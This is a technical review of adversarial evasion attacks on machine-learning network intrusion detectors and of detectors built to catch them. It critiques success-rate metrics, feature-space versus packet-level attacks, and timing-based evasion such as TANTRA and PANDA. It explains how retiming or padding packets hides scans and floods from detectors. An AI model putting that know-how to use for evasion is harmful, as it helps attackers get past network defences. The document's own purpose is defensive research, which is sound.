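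The size of the changes to each flow may do more to explain which detector performs better. Wang and colleagues let each feature move by at most 5% of its range. If Kumar and colleagues scaled their features to lie between 0 and 1, as is common, their limit of 0.3 allowed changes six times as large. A large, crude change can move a flow far from all known traffic, where Artifact's density test works best. It can also move the flow away from its original class, and the manifold test relies on the flow staying near that class.

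Despite the reversal, Kumar and colleagues ran the remaining experiments only on MANDA, partly because Artifact offers no way to limit the damage once it has found an adversarial example. This is a weak reason, because a defender can withhold a flow that Artifact flags just as easily as one that MANDA flags.

### What the success rate measures

An attack's success rate usually means the share of altered inputs that fool the intrusion model. Kumar and colleagues measure it after MANDA has removed the flows it considers adversarial:

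$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy before the attack} - \text{accuracy after filtering}}{\text{accuracy before the attack}} .$$

The table shows the effect in three cases. The paper's headline claim that NetDiffuser raises the success rate by up to 29.93 percentage points comes from the last row.

| Network and dataset | Attack | Accuracy before attack | After attack | After filtering | Success rate |
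|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer, UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | 89.12% | 16.43% | 62.23% | 30.18% |
| One-layer, UNSW-NB15 | Diffusion FGSM | 89.12% | 65.71% | 46.84% | 47.45% |
| One-layer, CICIDS2017 | FGSM | 95.30% | 5.59% | 70.96% | 25.54% |
| One-layer, CICIDS2017 | Diffusion FGSM | 95.30% | 70.10% | 70.29% | 26.24% |
| Five-layer, CICDDoS2019 | FGSM | 99.82% | 66.04% | 94.25% | 5.58% |
| Five-layer, CICDDoS2019 | Diffusion FGSM | 99.82% | 97.39% | 64.37% | 35.51% |

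Before filtering, plain FGSM was a much stronger attack than the diffusion version in all three cases. On CICDDoS2019, it lowered the five-layer network's accuracy by 33.78 points, compared with 2.43 for the diffusion version. The order reversed after filtering because MANDA's filter restored most of the accuracy lost to plain FGSM but lowered accuracy under the diffusion version by another 33.02 points. Most of the loss counted as NetDiffuser's success therefore appeared after the filter was applied.

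Because a filter doesn't change the intrusion model's labels, it can lower accuracy on the remaining traffic only by removing flows the model labelled correctly. At an accuracy of 97.39%, the model mislabels 261 of 10,000 altered flows. Even if the filter lets all 261 through, accuracy can fall to 64.37% only if no more than about 472 correctly labelled flows remain. The filter would have had to remove at least 9,267 of the 10,000 flows, nearly all of them correctly labelled.

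Either MANDA discarded traffic on that scale, or "accuracy after filtering" doesn't mean accuracy on the remaining traffic. Kumar and colleagues don't say which, but they may, for example, have counted every altered flow that passed the detector as an error, whatever label it received.

An altered attack escapes only if it gets past the detector and the intrusion model labels it benign, so under either reading the 35.51% is not the share of attacks that escaped. In the headline case, at most 2.61% of altered flows can have done both, because the model labelled the rest correctly. On UNSW-NB15 the maximum is much higher, at 34.29%, so the diffusion attack may pose a real threat there. The paper does not report the share of altered attacks that got past both systems, which would have measured that threat directly.

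Discarding correctly labelled flows could still harm the defender, particularly if the system blocks traffic and the flows are legitimate. But the goal of such an attack would be disruption rather than evasion.

Kumar and colleagues present the smaller loss of accuracy before filtering as an advantage, since a sharp drop might alert the operators. But operators of a live network can't measure accuracy, because they don't know the true labels of their traffic. They do see an alert for every disguised attack that the model still labels malicious.

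The same issue affects the AUC. Wang and colleagues tested MANDA only on altered flows that had fooled the intrusion model. Kumar and colleagues don't mention doing this. If they included all of the generated flows, many of the "adversarial examples" were failed attacks that the model had labelled correctly. The manifold test is unlikely to flag a correctly labelled flow, and missing one would lower the AUC without letting any attack through.

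### Is the rebuilt flow still the original attack?

Kumar and colleagues describe their adversarial examples as minimal perturbations of real flows. This is hard to square with an attack that turns the flow into noise first. Each noising step replaces $x_{t-1}$ with

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\beta_t$ sets its strength. With $\beta_t = 0.01$ at every step, the original value of each feature still has a weight of 0.61 after 100 steps, but only 0.007 after 1,000. In the second case, almost nothing of the original is left, and the diffusion model builds what is effectively a new flow. The paper's experimental settings don't include the number of steps or the values of $\beta_t$, although its description of the end point as random Gaussian noise suggests that little survives.

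The results suggest that at least the flow's class often survives. The model's labels matched the original ones 97.39% of the time. Because the CICDDoS2019 sample was half benign and half malicious, they would have matched only about half the time if the rebuilt flows had no connection to the originals. The noise may have been weaker than the description implies, or the diffusion model may have received the class as an extra input. Chen and colleagues' image method supplies the class this way, but NetDiffuser's published algorithm doesn't mention it.

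Some of the apparent successes could still be flows that changed class. The diffusion model has also learned from benign traffic, so it could turn a malicious flow into a benign one when it reconstructs the flow from noise. The intrusion model would then be correct to label it benign. NetDiffuser's algorithm checks only whether the label differs from the original, so it would make no further change at that step. If the label stayed benign through the remaining steps, the result would count as an adversarial example even though the attack had disappeared.

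Some researchers avoid this problem by creating artificial data whose true class is always known. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), the data lie on spheres, and a point's class depends only on its distance from the centre. The attack moves a point in any direction but returns it to its original distance from the centre after each step, so the point stays on the manifold and its true class cannot change. *When adversarial examples are excusable* uses artificial images whose correct labels a program can recompute anywhere on the manifold.

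Network traffic has no such rule. To check whether a generated flow is still an attack, a researcher has to turn it into packets, send them to a test machine and observe the effect, which Kumar and colleagues didn't do.

### Does statistical similarity mean that someone could send it?

Kumar and colleagues support their claim of realism mainly by comparing the distribution of the generated flows with that of the originals. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. For the one-layer network on UNSW-NB15, replacing FGSM with its diffusion version cut the Wasserstein distance from 0.1519 to 0.0187 and the MMD from 0.4904 to 0.0043. Correlations between features also stayed closer to those in real data.

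The diffusion version was sometimes farther from real traffic than ordinary PGD. Against the two-layer convolutional network on CICDDoS2019, for example, its Wasserstein distance was 0.1025, compared with 0.0366 for ordinary PGD. The published comparison doesn't include the distance between two samples of clean traffic, which would show how small these distances are when both groups are real.

The larger problem is that a group of flows can match real traffic on average while individual flows are impossible. For example, if the attack took a flow of five 200-byte packets and raised its minimum packet length to 240 bytes while the mean stayed at 200, nobody could send the resulting flow, because a minimum can't exceed the mean. This limit holds even in a dataset where the two features are only weakly correlated, so weak correlation doesn't show that they can be changed separately. Kumar and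 colleagues acknowledge that changing the minimum can affect the mean, but consider the features independent enough for their purpose. The diffusion model learns what typical traffic looks like and may correct some violations, but nothing in the algorithm enforces such limits. A manual check of some of the generated flows found no unrealistic values, but the paper doesn't describe a systematic test of the relations between features.

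Generating packets directly doesn't guarantee valid traffic either. Tsujikawa, Takemasa and Koizumi trained diffusion models on the individual bits of packets, arranged as images. They found that the generated traffic did not preserve the order of packet directions or of TCP flags, the markers that open, acknowledge and close a connection. These errors affect whether a connection works but would barely change many flow statistics.

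Kumar and colleagues claim to be the first to use natural adversarial examples against network intrusion detection. *DiffuPac* (2024) had already used a diffusion model to generate adversarial packets, aiming to make fewer unrealistic assumptions about what the attacker knows. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also argues for attacks designed around packets, because computer-vision methods can produce traffic that is invalid or no longer carries out the original attack. NetDiffuser reduces the risk of invalid traffic by staying close to real data, but its output is still a list of feature values, and the published tests don't rule out either problem.

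## Attacks that rewrite packets: what traffic-space limits do to each detector's assumption

NetDiffuser and the attack in MANDA's experiments produce feature vectors, not packets. An attacker who has to send packets can't produce many of those vectors, but can make much larger changes as long as the traffic still serves its purpose.

### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that a real adversarial object has to meet. For network traffic, they mean roughly the following:

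- The attacker must be able to make the change. Attackers can delay or pad their own packets but can't alter the victim's replies.
- The traffic must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this condition by a chosen set of tests. A port scan might pass if it still finds the same open ports.
- The traffic must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
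- The change must survive any processing that comes before the model. A firewall that discards malformed packets would undo an attack that depends on them.

Let $z$ be the original traffic, $\varphi$ the feature extractor and $x=\varphi(z)$ the original features. An attacker who wants to change the features by $\delta$ looks for a permitted sequence of changes $T$, but usually ends up with

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta .$$

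The vector $\eta$ holds the side-effect features, the unplanned changes that come with meeting the four conditions.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a traffic-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real traffic imposes. A system that resisted every feature vector within those limits would therefore resist every packet attack. This guarantee fails if the limits exclude vectors that packets can produce, as MANDA's 5% cap does. Conversely, a feature-space attack always has a traffic-space counterpart if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value. That is realistic for image pixels, but not for features that all depend on the same packet times.

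### What one late packet changes

The table shows how three delays affect the earlier flow of five 200-byte packets sent a tenth of a second apart.

| Feature | Original | Last packet 0.2 s late | Every gap 0.05 s longer | Third packet 0.05 s late, the rest on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Mean gap | 0.1 s | 0.15 s | 0.15 s | 0.1 s |
| Variance of the gaps | 0 | 0.0075 s² | 0 | 0.00125 s² |
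| Packets per second | 12.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Delaying only the last packet changes the flow's duration, mean gap and packet rate, and makes the spacing between packets irregular. Lengthening every gap equally avoids the irregular spacing but still changes the other three features.

Researchers who work with feature vectors try to capture such links in rules, but the rules can exclude possible traffic or allow impossible traffic. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras let their attacks change 22 mostly time-based features by up to 20% each. One rule forbids changes to the timing statistics of any flow whose gaps between packets are all equal. Another requires the mean gap minus the standard deviation to be at least as large as the shortest gap. Anyone could send the flow with the late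 last packet, but it breaks both rules. Its gaps were equal before the change, and its mean gap minus the standard deviation is now $0.15 - 0.087 = 0.063$, which is less than the shortest gap of 0.1.

The rules also let the gaps between outgoing packets grow while the packet rate stays the same, which is seldom possible with real packets. The attacks evaded detection in up to 35.7% of cases. Because the rules exclude some real flows and admit some impossible ones, that figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the evasion rate an attacker could achieve by sending packets.

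Debicha, in *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, recalculates the dependent features whenever the attack changes a feature that an attacker controls. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, argue that changes which ignore the links between features are likely to look anomalous or unrealistic.

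### How Kitsune scores a packet

Two of the main studies of packet-level attacks target Kitsune, an intrusion model that learns from a network's own traffic without labels. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, designed it to run on simple routers. It scores each packet as follows:

1. When a packet arrives, Kitsune updates 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines. There are 23 statistics for each of five time windows, which range from 100 milliseconds to one minute. They cover packet sizes, packet counts and the gaps between packets.
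2. It splits the statistics into small groups of correlated features. Kitsune works out these groups during training.
3. A small autoencoder for each group rebuilds its features and reports the reconstruction error.
4. A final autoencoder takes all of these errors as its input. Its own reconstruction error is the packet's score.
5. Kitsune raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold, which is the highest score from training multiplied by a sensitivity setting.

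Timing also affects statistics that don't measure gaps, because older packets have less weight. After $t$ seconds, a packet's weight is multiplied by $2^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is larger for shorter windows. In the shortest window, where $\lambda = 5$, the weighted packet count for the five-packet flow ends at 2.81. If the last packet is 0.2 seconds late, it ends at 1.91, about a third lower. In the one-minute window, where $\lambda = 0.01$, the count is 4.99 either way. When packets differ in size, a delay also changes the weighted average packet size, even though the packets themselves are unchanged.

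Kitsune scores traffic by reconstruction error, so attacks on it show how that error responds to altered packets, even though Kitsune isn't designed to recognise tampering. *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019) had already tested Kitsune's autoencoders by changing feature vectors, but this didn't establish whether changing packets could have the same effect.

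### What Han and colleagues measured

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020), Han, Wang and colleagues altered recorded attacks from the Kitsune dataset and CICIDS2017. They kept every original packet in order, but could change the gaps between packets and insert extra packets that the victim would ignore. In the main tests, they could add up to half as many packets as the original traffic contained and extend its duration to up to five times the original.

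The attacker can't see the intrusion model's weights, labels or scores. Instead, the attacker picks a target vector that a surrogate model classifies as benign but that lies close to the original attack, then searches for permitted packet changes that bring the traffic's features close to that target.

The table gives the share of malicious packets that Kitsune detected before the change and missed afterwards. Han and colleagues measured the drawbacks by replaying the traffic on test machines.

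| Attack | Missed, attacker knows the features | Missed, attacker doesn't know them | Cost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan for vulnerable devices | 99.42% | 83.46% | 3.0 times as long |
| Fuzzing (sending odd inputs to find flaws) | 98.69% | 82.68% | None, 24% shorter |
| Port scan | 97.66% | 35.56% | 4.1 times as long |
| Flood using SSDP, a device-discovery protocol | 78.53% | 53.19% | 39% less bandwidth |
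| Password guessing | 71.81% | 49.50% | 4.0 times as long |
| Distributed flood | 55.94% | 33.06% | 36% less bandwidth |

The extra packets rarely exposed the attack. Counting them along with the original packets lowered the evasion rate by less than three percentage points in most cases. Even a crude change, spreading out the packets at random, hid 63.28% of the botnet scan's malicious traffic from Kitsune, though it hid only 13.74% of the distributed flood.

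Han and colleagues attribute the flood's poor result to its original score, which was many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other attacks. Altering the packets cut the score by 99.99% on average, yet 44% of the packets that Kitsune had detected stayed above the threshold.

The researchers conclude that the altered traffic keeps its malicious function. The evidence is good for the scans, which found the same eight devices and the same three open ports as before, and for password guessing, which still made all 60 attempts. For the floods and the fuzzing, they had no way to measure the effect on the victim. The floods lost more than a third of their bandwidth, and nobody checked whether the remaining bandwidth was enough to overwhelm a server.

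Han and colleagues also tried the attack on six kinds of model with two sets of features, one computed for each packet, as in Kitsune, and the other for each flow. Averaged over the six models, evasion was 55.6% with packet features and 45.2% with flow features for the botnet scan, and 57.4% and 36.9% respectively for the distributed flood. Flow features were harder to manipulate on average, which is encouraging for detectors such as MANDA that use them. For the support vector machine, however, evasion for the botnet scan rose from 40.31% with packet features to 84.62% with flow features.

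An earlier white-box attack by Hashemi and two colleagues did worse in all of these comparisons. An attacker who can see the model should do at least as well as one who can't, so the earlier attack's search method was probably poor. Han and colleagues used default settings and did not try to maximise their evasion rates, so a more determined attacker might exceed these figures too.

### Removing the features an attack exploits

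Han and colleagues tested three defences for Kitsune. One was retraining it on adversarial feature vectors, which gave small and unstable improvements. The researchers suggest that retraining makes suitable target vectors harder to find but doesn't stop packet changes from exploiting the most vulnerable features. Another was standard feature selection, which kept the 80% of features most useful for detection and helped in some cases.

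The third defence simulates the attack, measures how far each feature moves towards the attacker's target, and removes the 20% of features that are easiest to exploit. This reduced the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases and changed the F1 score for ordinary detection by no more than 5%.

The result depends on the attack used to identify the vulnerable features. An attacker who changes packets differently may exploit other features, and the published tests don't include one who redesigns the attack around the reduced feature set. All three defences strengthen the intrusion model itself and don't detect tampering.

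### Changing only the timing

*TANTRA* (Sharon, Liu and colleagues, 2021) changes only when packets are sent. The attacker trains a neural network on benign packets from the target network to predict the gap before each packet, then sends the malicious packets with the predicted gaps. This requires a recording of the target's benign traffic but no knowledge of the intrusion detection model.

Sharon and colleagues tested eight attacks against three anomaly scorers. Retiming the packets reduced average detection from 70.61% to 0.17% for Kitsune's autoencoders, from 61.11% to 1.55% for a single autoencoder, and from 51.87% to 4.48% for an isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. Some of the attacks were already hard to detect before retiming; the isolation forest detected only 0.83% of one botnet's packets.

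The abstract reports an average evasion rate of 99.99%. In the most favourable published setting, where the neural network considers the previous 150 packets, detection averaged 0.10% over nine combinations of attack and model, or about 99.90% evasion. This small difference matters less than the fact that only one attack, in which someone intercepts traffic between two machines, was tested against Kitsune over a live connection. All of that attack's scores stayed below the threshold, although they rose slightly partway through, perhaps because of network delays and replies.

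Sharon and colleagues argue that leaving the contents of packets alone guarantees a working attack. This doesn't follow for attacks that depend on speed, and they don't report how much the retiming slowed the attacks. Their SSDP flood had about 1.5 million packets in four minutes, or roughly 6,200 per second. If the gaps between benign packets were ten times as long on average, the retimed flood would last 40 minutes at a tenth of the rate. Kitsune would miss it, but it might also be too slow to affect the victim.

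They also trained three classifiers to separate benign traffic from retimed attacks. Each classifier was trained on three kinds of attack and tested on a fourth. On average, the classifiers detected 45.93% of the retimed traffic at a false-positive rate of 20.97%. A naive Bayes classifier detected all the traffic from two of the attacks, with no false alarms, and none from the other two. The tests contained no unaltered attacks, so the classifiers may have recognised malicious traffic in general rather than the retiming.

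The newest timing attack, presented in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), moves packets as little as possible from their original times. The paper, which concerns industrial networks, points out that TANTRA puts no limit on how far packets move. The new attack also uses no benign recording and no trained model. A detector that works against one of these attacks may fail against the other.

### Reconstruction error under benign timing

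Neither Han and colleagues nor Sharon and colleagues tested MANDA, Artifact or DLL-IDS. Other researchers tested two separate detectors against PANDA, another attack that alters packet timing. For most of the signals, a detector's response can only be inferred from the results on intrusion models.

The evidence is most direct for reconstruction error. Sharon and colleagues measured it before and after retiming, and for most of the traffic they tested, it fell from above the threshold to below it. The autoencoders were trained only on benign traffic, so this confirms what had previously only been inferred, that a disguised attack can have a lower error than the same attack undisguised.

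Changing only the timing was enough to evade Kitsune, even though 16 of the 23 statistics in each of its time windows describe packet sizes. Retiming affects these 16 only through the weights given to older packets, so anything unusual about the malicious packets' sizes was too slight to raise an alert. TANTRA's neural network also uses packet sizes when it predicts the gap between packets, so the retimed traffic should contain fewer odd combinations of size and timing.

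A detector trained on unmodified traffic, both benign and malicious, might do better. A retimed flood combines the packet sizes of a flood with the timing of other traffic, and the training data may not contain that combination in either class. RePO's masks should make an autoencoder more sensitive to such combinations. This is an inference, and a flexible autoencoder might reconstruct them well too.

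### How far past the boundary the packets land

A boundary test should be fairly well suited to detecting Han and colleagues' attack. The attack's target vectors lie where the surrogate model is least certain, and an attacker has a reason to stay there, since moving deeper into the benign region tends to require more delay and extra packets. When Han and colleagues steered the botnet traffic towards randomly chosen targets, the distance to the target had a correlation of 0.87 with the overhead in delay and extra packets, counting only cases in which the search covered at least 70% of the distance.

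Side effects make a flow's final position less predictable. Suppose the target lies 0.02 past the boundary. If side effects move the flow 0.05 further from the boundary, it ends up 0.07 past it, where noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 flips the label 24% of the time, compared with 42% at the target. If they move it 0.05 the other way, it ends up 0.03 short of the boundary, and the intrusion model still labels it malicious. Only the first flow evades the model, so the attacks that a boundary test has to catch will tend to lie further past the boundary than their targets.

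Traffic limits may also help the defender. Pierazzi and colleagues show that an attacker who seeks the most confident wrong label can't get higher confidence by rewriting packets than by choosing the features freely. The limits therefore cap how far into the wrong class an attack can go, although the cap may be too high to help.

TANTRA imitates typical benign timing rather than aiming at the decision boundary, and typical benign flows may lie far from that boundary. The attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* keeps timing changes small, so its flows should lie closer to the boundary. A boundary test would then be better at catching the attack with the smaller change, while a reconstruction test should be better at catching the one with the larger change. This remains inference, because none of these studies ran a noise test on the altered traffic.

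### Whether altered attacks keep their neighbours

MANDA's manifold test assumes that a working attack must stay near other attacks. Han and colleagues' altered botnet scan tests part of this assumption. It still made all 8,500 original scans and found the same devices, but Kitsune missed 99.42% of the packets it had detected before the change. So an attack can still work after its features change enough to look benign to a model trained only on benign traffic.

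A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the scan left its malicious neighbours. Autoencoders can over-generalise, so a low error is only weak evidence that the scan is close to benign traffic. The method also looks for targets close to the original attack, so many altered scans may still have had other attacks around them, and MANDA might catch those. But they would have stayed close because the attacker wanted to save time and packets, and a more patient attacker could move them further from the original attack.

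TANTRA is a harder case for a manifold test because it moves timing specifically towards benign traffic. If most of the features describe timing, a retimed attack could end up among benign flows, but features such as packet sizes and connection counts would keep it closer to its original class. Nobody measured this for TANTRA either.

Han and colleagues' tests partly support the idea that an attack must stay close to its neighbours to keep working. The distributed flood, which needs volume, was the hardest to hide, and trying to hide it cut its bandwidth by 36%. A slower flood also does the victim less harm, so the defender benefits even when the detector misses it. The port scan took 27 seconds instead of 6.6 but still returned complete results, and password guessing slowed from about 21 attempts per second to five. Few attackers would mind delays of that size, so traffic-space limits offer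 much less protection against scanning and guessing than against floods.

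## Detecting timing changes in packets: two detectors tested against PANDA

Han and colleagues' attack and TANTRA both hid malicious traffic by changing its timing, but neither study tested a separate detector on the altered traffic. In July 2026, Bunzel and Siwakoti published two detectors for altered timing and tested them against PANDA, an attack whose method comes from image classification. Both detectors focus on the gaps between packets, the only field PANDA changes in these tests.

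### Turning packets into an image

An attacker who has computed new flow statistics usually can't work back to packets that would produce them. Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PANDA*, tried to get round this by choosing a representation that converts back into packets. The attack has four steps:

1. Write a series of packets as an image.
2. Train a surrogate intrusion model on such images.
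3. Run an ordinary image attack against the surrogate.
4. Convert the altered image back into packets and use them against the target model.

In Bunzel and Siwakoti's tests, each image is 235 by 235 pixels and covers a window of 235 packets, one per row. Each pixel is a bit from fields such as the addresses, the port numbers and the frame length. The attack may change only the 32 columns that hold the time since the previous packet, which make up 7,520 of the 55,225 pixels, or 13.6%.

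The attack is FGSM with a mask. Let $M$ be 1 in the timing columns and 0 elsewhere, and let $E$ be the surrogate's reconstruction error. An attacker who wants to lower that error computes

$$x' = x - \epsilon\, M \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x E(x)),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel. Every timing bit with a non-zero gradient moves by $\epsilon$, and the mask protects all the other bits.

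Bunzel and Siwakoti say these changes preserve the meaning of the attack. As with TANTRA, that is more plausible for a port scan than for a flood. A window can also include the victim's replies. If the mask covers those rows, the attack changes gaps that the attacker can't set directly.

### The share of error in the timing columns

The first detector, the Residual Localisation Detector (RLD), uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error in a different way from MagNet. Instead of asking how large the error is, it asks where in the image the error falls. If $e_{ij}$ is the error at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $T$ is the set of timing columns, the share is

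$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j\in T} e_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_j e_{ij}} .$$

An error spread evenly over the image would give a share of 0.136. A much higher share suggests a problem with the timing in particular.

The invented windows below show what RLD adds to the intrusion model. In this example, the model raises an alert when the total error exceeds 1.7, and RLD flags a window when the timing share exceeds 50%.

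| Window | Error in timing columns | Error in other columns | Total | Timing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Undisguised scan | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 20% |
| The same scan with altered timing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Undisguised flood with very short gaps | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 60% |

The altered scan gets past the intrusion model, but RLD flags it. RLD also correctly lets the undisguised scan through, even though that scan has a larger total error. A threshold on total error could not flag the altered scan without also flagging the undisguised one. RLD therefore improves on a plain reconstruction test, where undisguised attacks tend to look more suspicious than disguised ones. However, it wrongly flags the flood in the last row, which nobody has tampered with, because that attack is unusual mainly in its timing.

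The third row also assumes that the error in the other columns fell from 1.6 to 0.5, even though the attack didn't touch them. This can happen because an autoencoder computes its reconstruction from the whole image, so changing one part of the input can improve the reconstruction of another. But the attack could also lower the total by making the timing itself easier to reconstruct. If the timing error fell from 0.4 to 0.05 and the rest stayed at 1.6, the total would be 1.65 and the timing share only 3%, so the scan would pass both tests.

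Bunzel and Siwakoti also found that the reconstruction error rose as $\epsilon$ increased from 0.1 to 0.5, then fell. They describe 0.5 as the best setting, which is strange if this error is the anomaly score, since an attacker wants a low score. They may have measured a different error, for example one from the image-based model rather than the target. Either way, a setting that leaves large errors in the timing columns gives RLD more to detect than one that leaves smaller errors.

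### An autoencoder for timing alone

The second detector, Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency (FPC), trains a small autoencoder on only the timing bits instead of the full image. It works on values taken from the packets, so it can run on an ordinary packet recording.

Leaving out the other fields prevents an odd port number or packet size from affecting the result, but it also removes context. Two windows with identical gaps get identical scores whatever else their packets contain, even though a gap of one millisecond is normal in a video stream and unusual in a sensor's hourly report. FPC can therefore detect sequences of gaps that are rare in its training data, but not ordinary sequences that occur in the wrong kind of traffic.

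An undisguised flood is a problem for FPC as well as RLD, because a small autoencoder trained only on benign traffic would probably do badly at reconstructing the very short gaps between the flood's packets.

### Results on traffic from household devices

The tests used *UQ-IoT-IDS2021* (Kim and He, 2022), a set of recordings from a small network of smartphones, a smart TV, cameras, smart speakers and Raspberry Pi computers at the University of Queensland. The benign recordings cover a week of normal activity in seven files. The malicious recordings cover nine kinds of attack, including port scanning, password guessing and four kinds of flood, with a separate recording for each type of device under each attack.

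| Detector | Form of the altered traffic | Altered windows detected | Clean windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLD | Arrays in memory | 99.72% | 2 of 39,058 (0.005%) |
| FPC | Packets saved to a file and read back | 98.6% | 1 of 1,342 (0.07%) |

The second false-positive rate is much less certain than the first because it is based on only one false alarm in 1,342 windows. Even if the windows are independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4% at the 95% confidence level, compared with about 0.02% for RLD.

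In their abstract, Bunzel and Siwakoti describe both detectors as near-perfect, with true-positive and true-negative rates of at least 0.99 across the traffic they tested. FPC's overall detection rate is slightly below that. More seriously, two detection rates for one device were only 0.28 and 0.24. An overall rate can hide such a failure, which would leave the device's owner with very little protection. If 1% of the altered windows come from one device, and a detector catches 24% of those and all of the others, its overall rate is still 99.24%.

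For a fair test, the clean windows should include undisguised scans and floods as well as benign traffic. Bunzel and Siwakoti used benign, malicious and adversarial traffic in their evaluation, but they describe the defender's problem as telling benign flows from altered malicious ones. The totals of 39,058 and 1,342 alone don't show how many windows held undisguised attacks. If most windows were benign, the low false-positive rates show mainly that the detectors rarely flag normal traffic, and are little evidence of how they would handle the flood in the worked example.

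### Saving the packets undoes most of the attack

Bunzel and Siwakoti found that PANDA's changes lose most of their effect when someone saves the altered traffic as packets and reads it back. Saving rounds the packet times, and the anomaly score then returns almost to its value before the attack. They report this as a limit on the practical threat from the current version of PANDA.

The way recordings store time is part of the explanation. *PCAP Capture File Format* (Harris and Richardson, 2026) describes the older of the two common formats, which stores each timestamp as whole seconds plus a whole number of microseconds or nanoseconds. A marker at the start of the file gives the unit. In a microsecond file, rounding to the nearest microsecond moves each timestamp by at most half a microsecond, so it changes the gap between two packets by at most one microsecond.

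Rounding this small would barely affect a delay of 50 milliseconds. If rounding alone removed the evasive effect, the attack must have relied on differences of about a microsecond or less. A file with nanosecond timestamps would preserve more of these differences, but a real network wouldn't, because queues in routers and operating systems routinely vary a packet's arrival time by much more.

The size of the attack's steps suggests another cause, although Bunzel and Siwakoti didn't test this inference. A timing bit starts at 0 or 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, every bit the attack changes becomes 0.5, or a value outside the range from 0 to 1 if the attack doesn't clip its result. PANDA's images convert back into packets exactly only if every pixel is 0 or 1, so the attacked image can't be converted back exactly.

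A shorter invented example shows what can follow. Suppose that eight bits store a gap in milliseconds. A gap of 100 milliseconds is 01100100, since $64+32+4=100$. The attack lowers the bit worth 64 and raises the bit worth 1, so both become 0.5. Whoever turns this row back into a gap has to choose a rule:

| Rule for the two half bits | Resulting gap | Bits after the packets are read back |
|---|---|---|
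| Round both up | 101 ms | 01100101 |
| Round both down | 36 ms | 00100100 |
| Count each at half its worth, then round the gap up | 69 ms | 01000101 |

None of these rows is the one the attack computed. The first is almost the original gap, so the anomaly score would probably return almost to its original value. The third changes the gap considerably, but it also changes the bit worth 32 from 1 to 0, a change the attack did not include. The surrogate's gradient treats the bits as separate pixels, but a real gap determines all of them together. The bits are side-effect features of the kind Pierazzi and colleagues describe, produced here by binary arithmetic instead of by links between flow statistics.

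An attacker could avoid half bits by using a step of 1 and clipping the result, which flips a bit completely or leaves it alone. But the bits represent very different amounts of time. If the 32 bits held a whole number of microseconds, flipping the lowest would move the packet by a millionth of a second and flipping the highest would move it by about 36 minutes. FGSM uses the same step size for both. A better attack would search over gaps an attacker can actually produce and recompute the bits each time, much as Han and colleagues searched over permitted packet changes.

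### What the two tests measured

RLD's detection rate was measured on altered arrays that were never turned into packets. If the timing bits in those arrays still included values other than 0 and 1, a detector that only checked for such values would have done at least as well, catching every altered window with no false alarms on clean traffic. That check would be useless on a network, where every bit a monitor reads is 0 or 1. RLD may rely on changes that would survive conversion to packets, but a test on arrays can't show that.

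FPC's result comes from saved packets, which makes it more realistic in one respect. But those packets had largely lost their ability to evade the intrusion model. Their anomaly scores were close to that of the original attack, so many of them would probably have triggered the intrusion model without a second detector.

Bunzel and Siwakoti call FPC's performance on these packets encouraging, but how encouraging it is depends on what the 1,342 clean windows contained. If all of them were benign, the detector had to separate benign traffic from attacks that looked like attacks again, which is ordinary intrusion detection. If they included the same attacks before alteration, the result is more impressive, because FPC must have detected a trace of tampering that survived the rounding.

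A paired test would settle this by running the detector on each attack recording before and after PANDA alters it, and counting how often the detector flags only the altered copy. The unaltered copy should go through the same conversion to an image and back to a file. Otherwise the detector might learn to recognise a by-product of the conversion, such as the way it rounds times, that would be missing from an attack sent by other means.

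Neither test therefore covers packets that can be sent and still fool the intrusion model, so the paper's conclusion that PANDA-style attacks are feasible against realistic traffic has little support, at least for the version tested. The loss of effect fits the argument of *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which kept that claim in its title when it was revised in March 2026. But not all timing attacks lose their effect, since one of TANTRA's retimed attacks evaded Kitsune over a live connection.

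### When the attacker changes something else

Both detectors have an advantage because they target the field that PANDA alters. If an attacker changed packet lengths instead, the timing bits that FPC checks would be unaltered. RLD would do worse than if it had no special region, since errors in the length columns reduce the timing share. Bunzel and Siwakoti say later versions should monitor frame lengths, ports and addresses. Each field could have a separate test, but each test would need its own threshold and add false alarms.

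The thresholds come from a single dataset, and the detection rates of 0.28 and 0.24 suggest that they may not suit every device even within that dataset. Connected devices often send traffic on a regular schedule, which makes unusual gaps easier to recognise. Normal timing varies much more on an office network, where people browse, hold video calls and copy large files. A defender would have to choose new thresholds there, and clean and altered windows might be much harder to tell apart.

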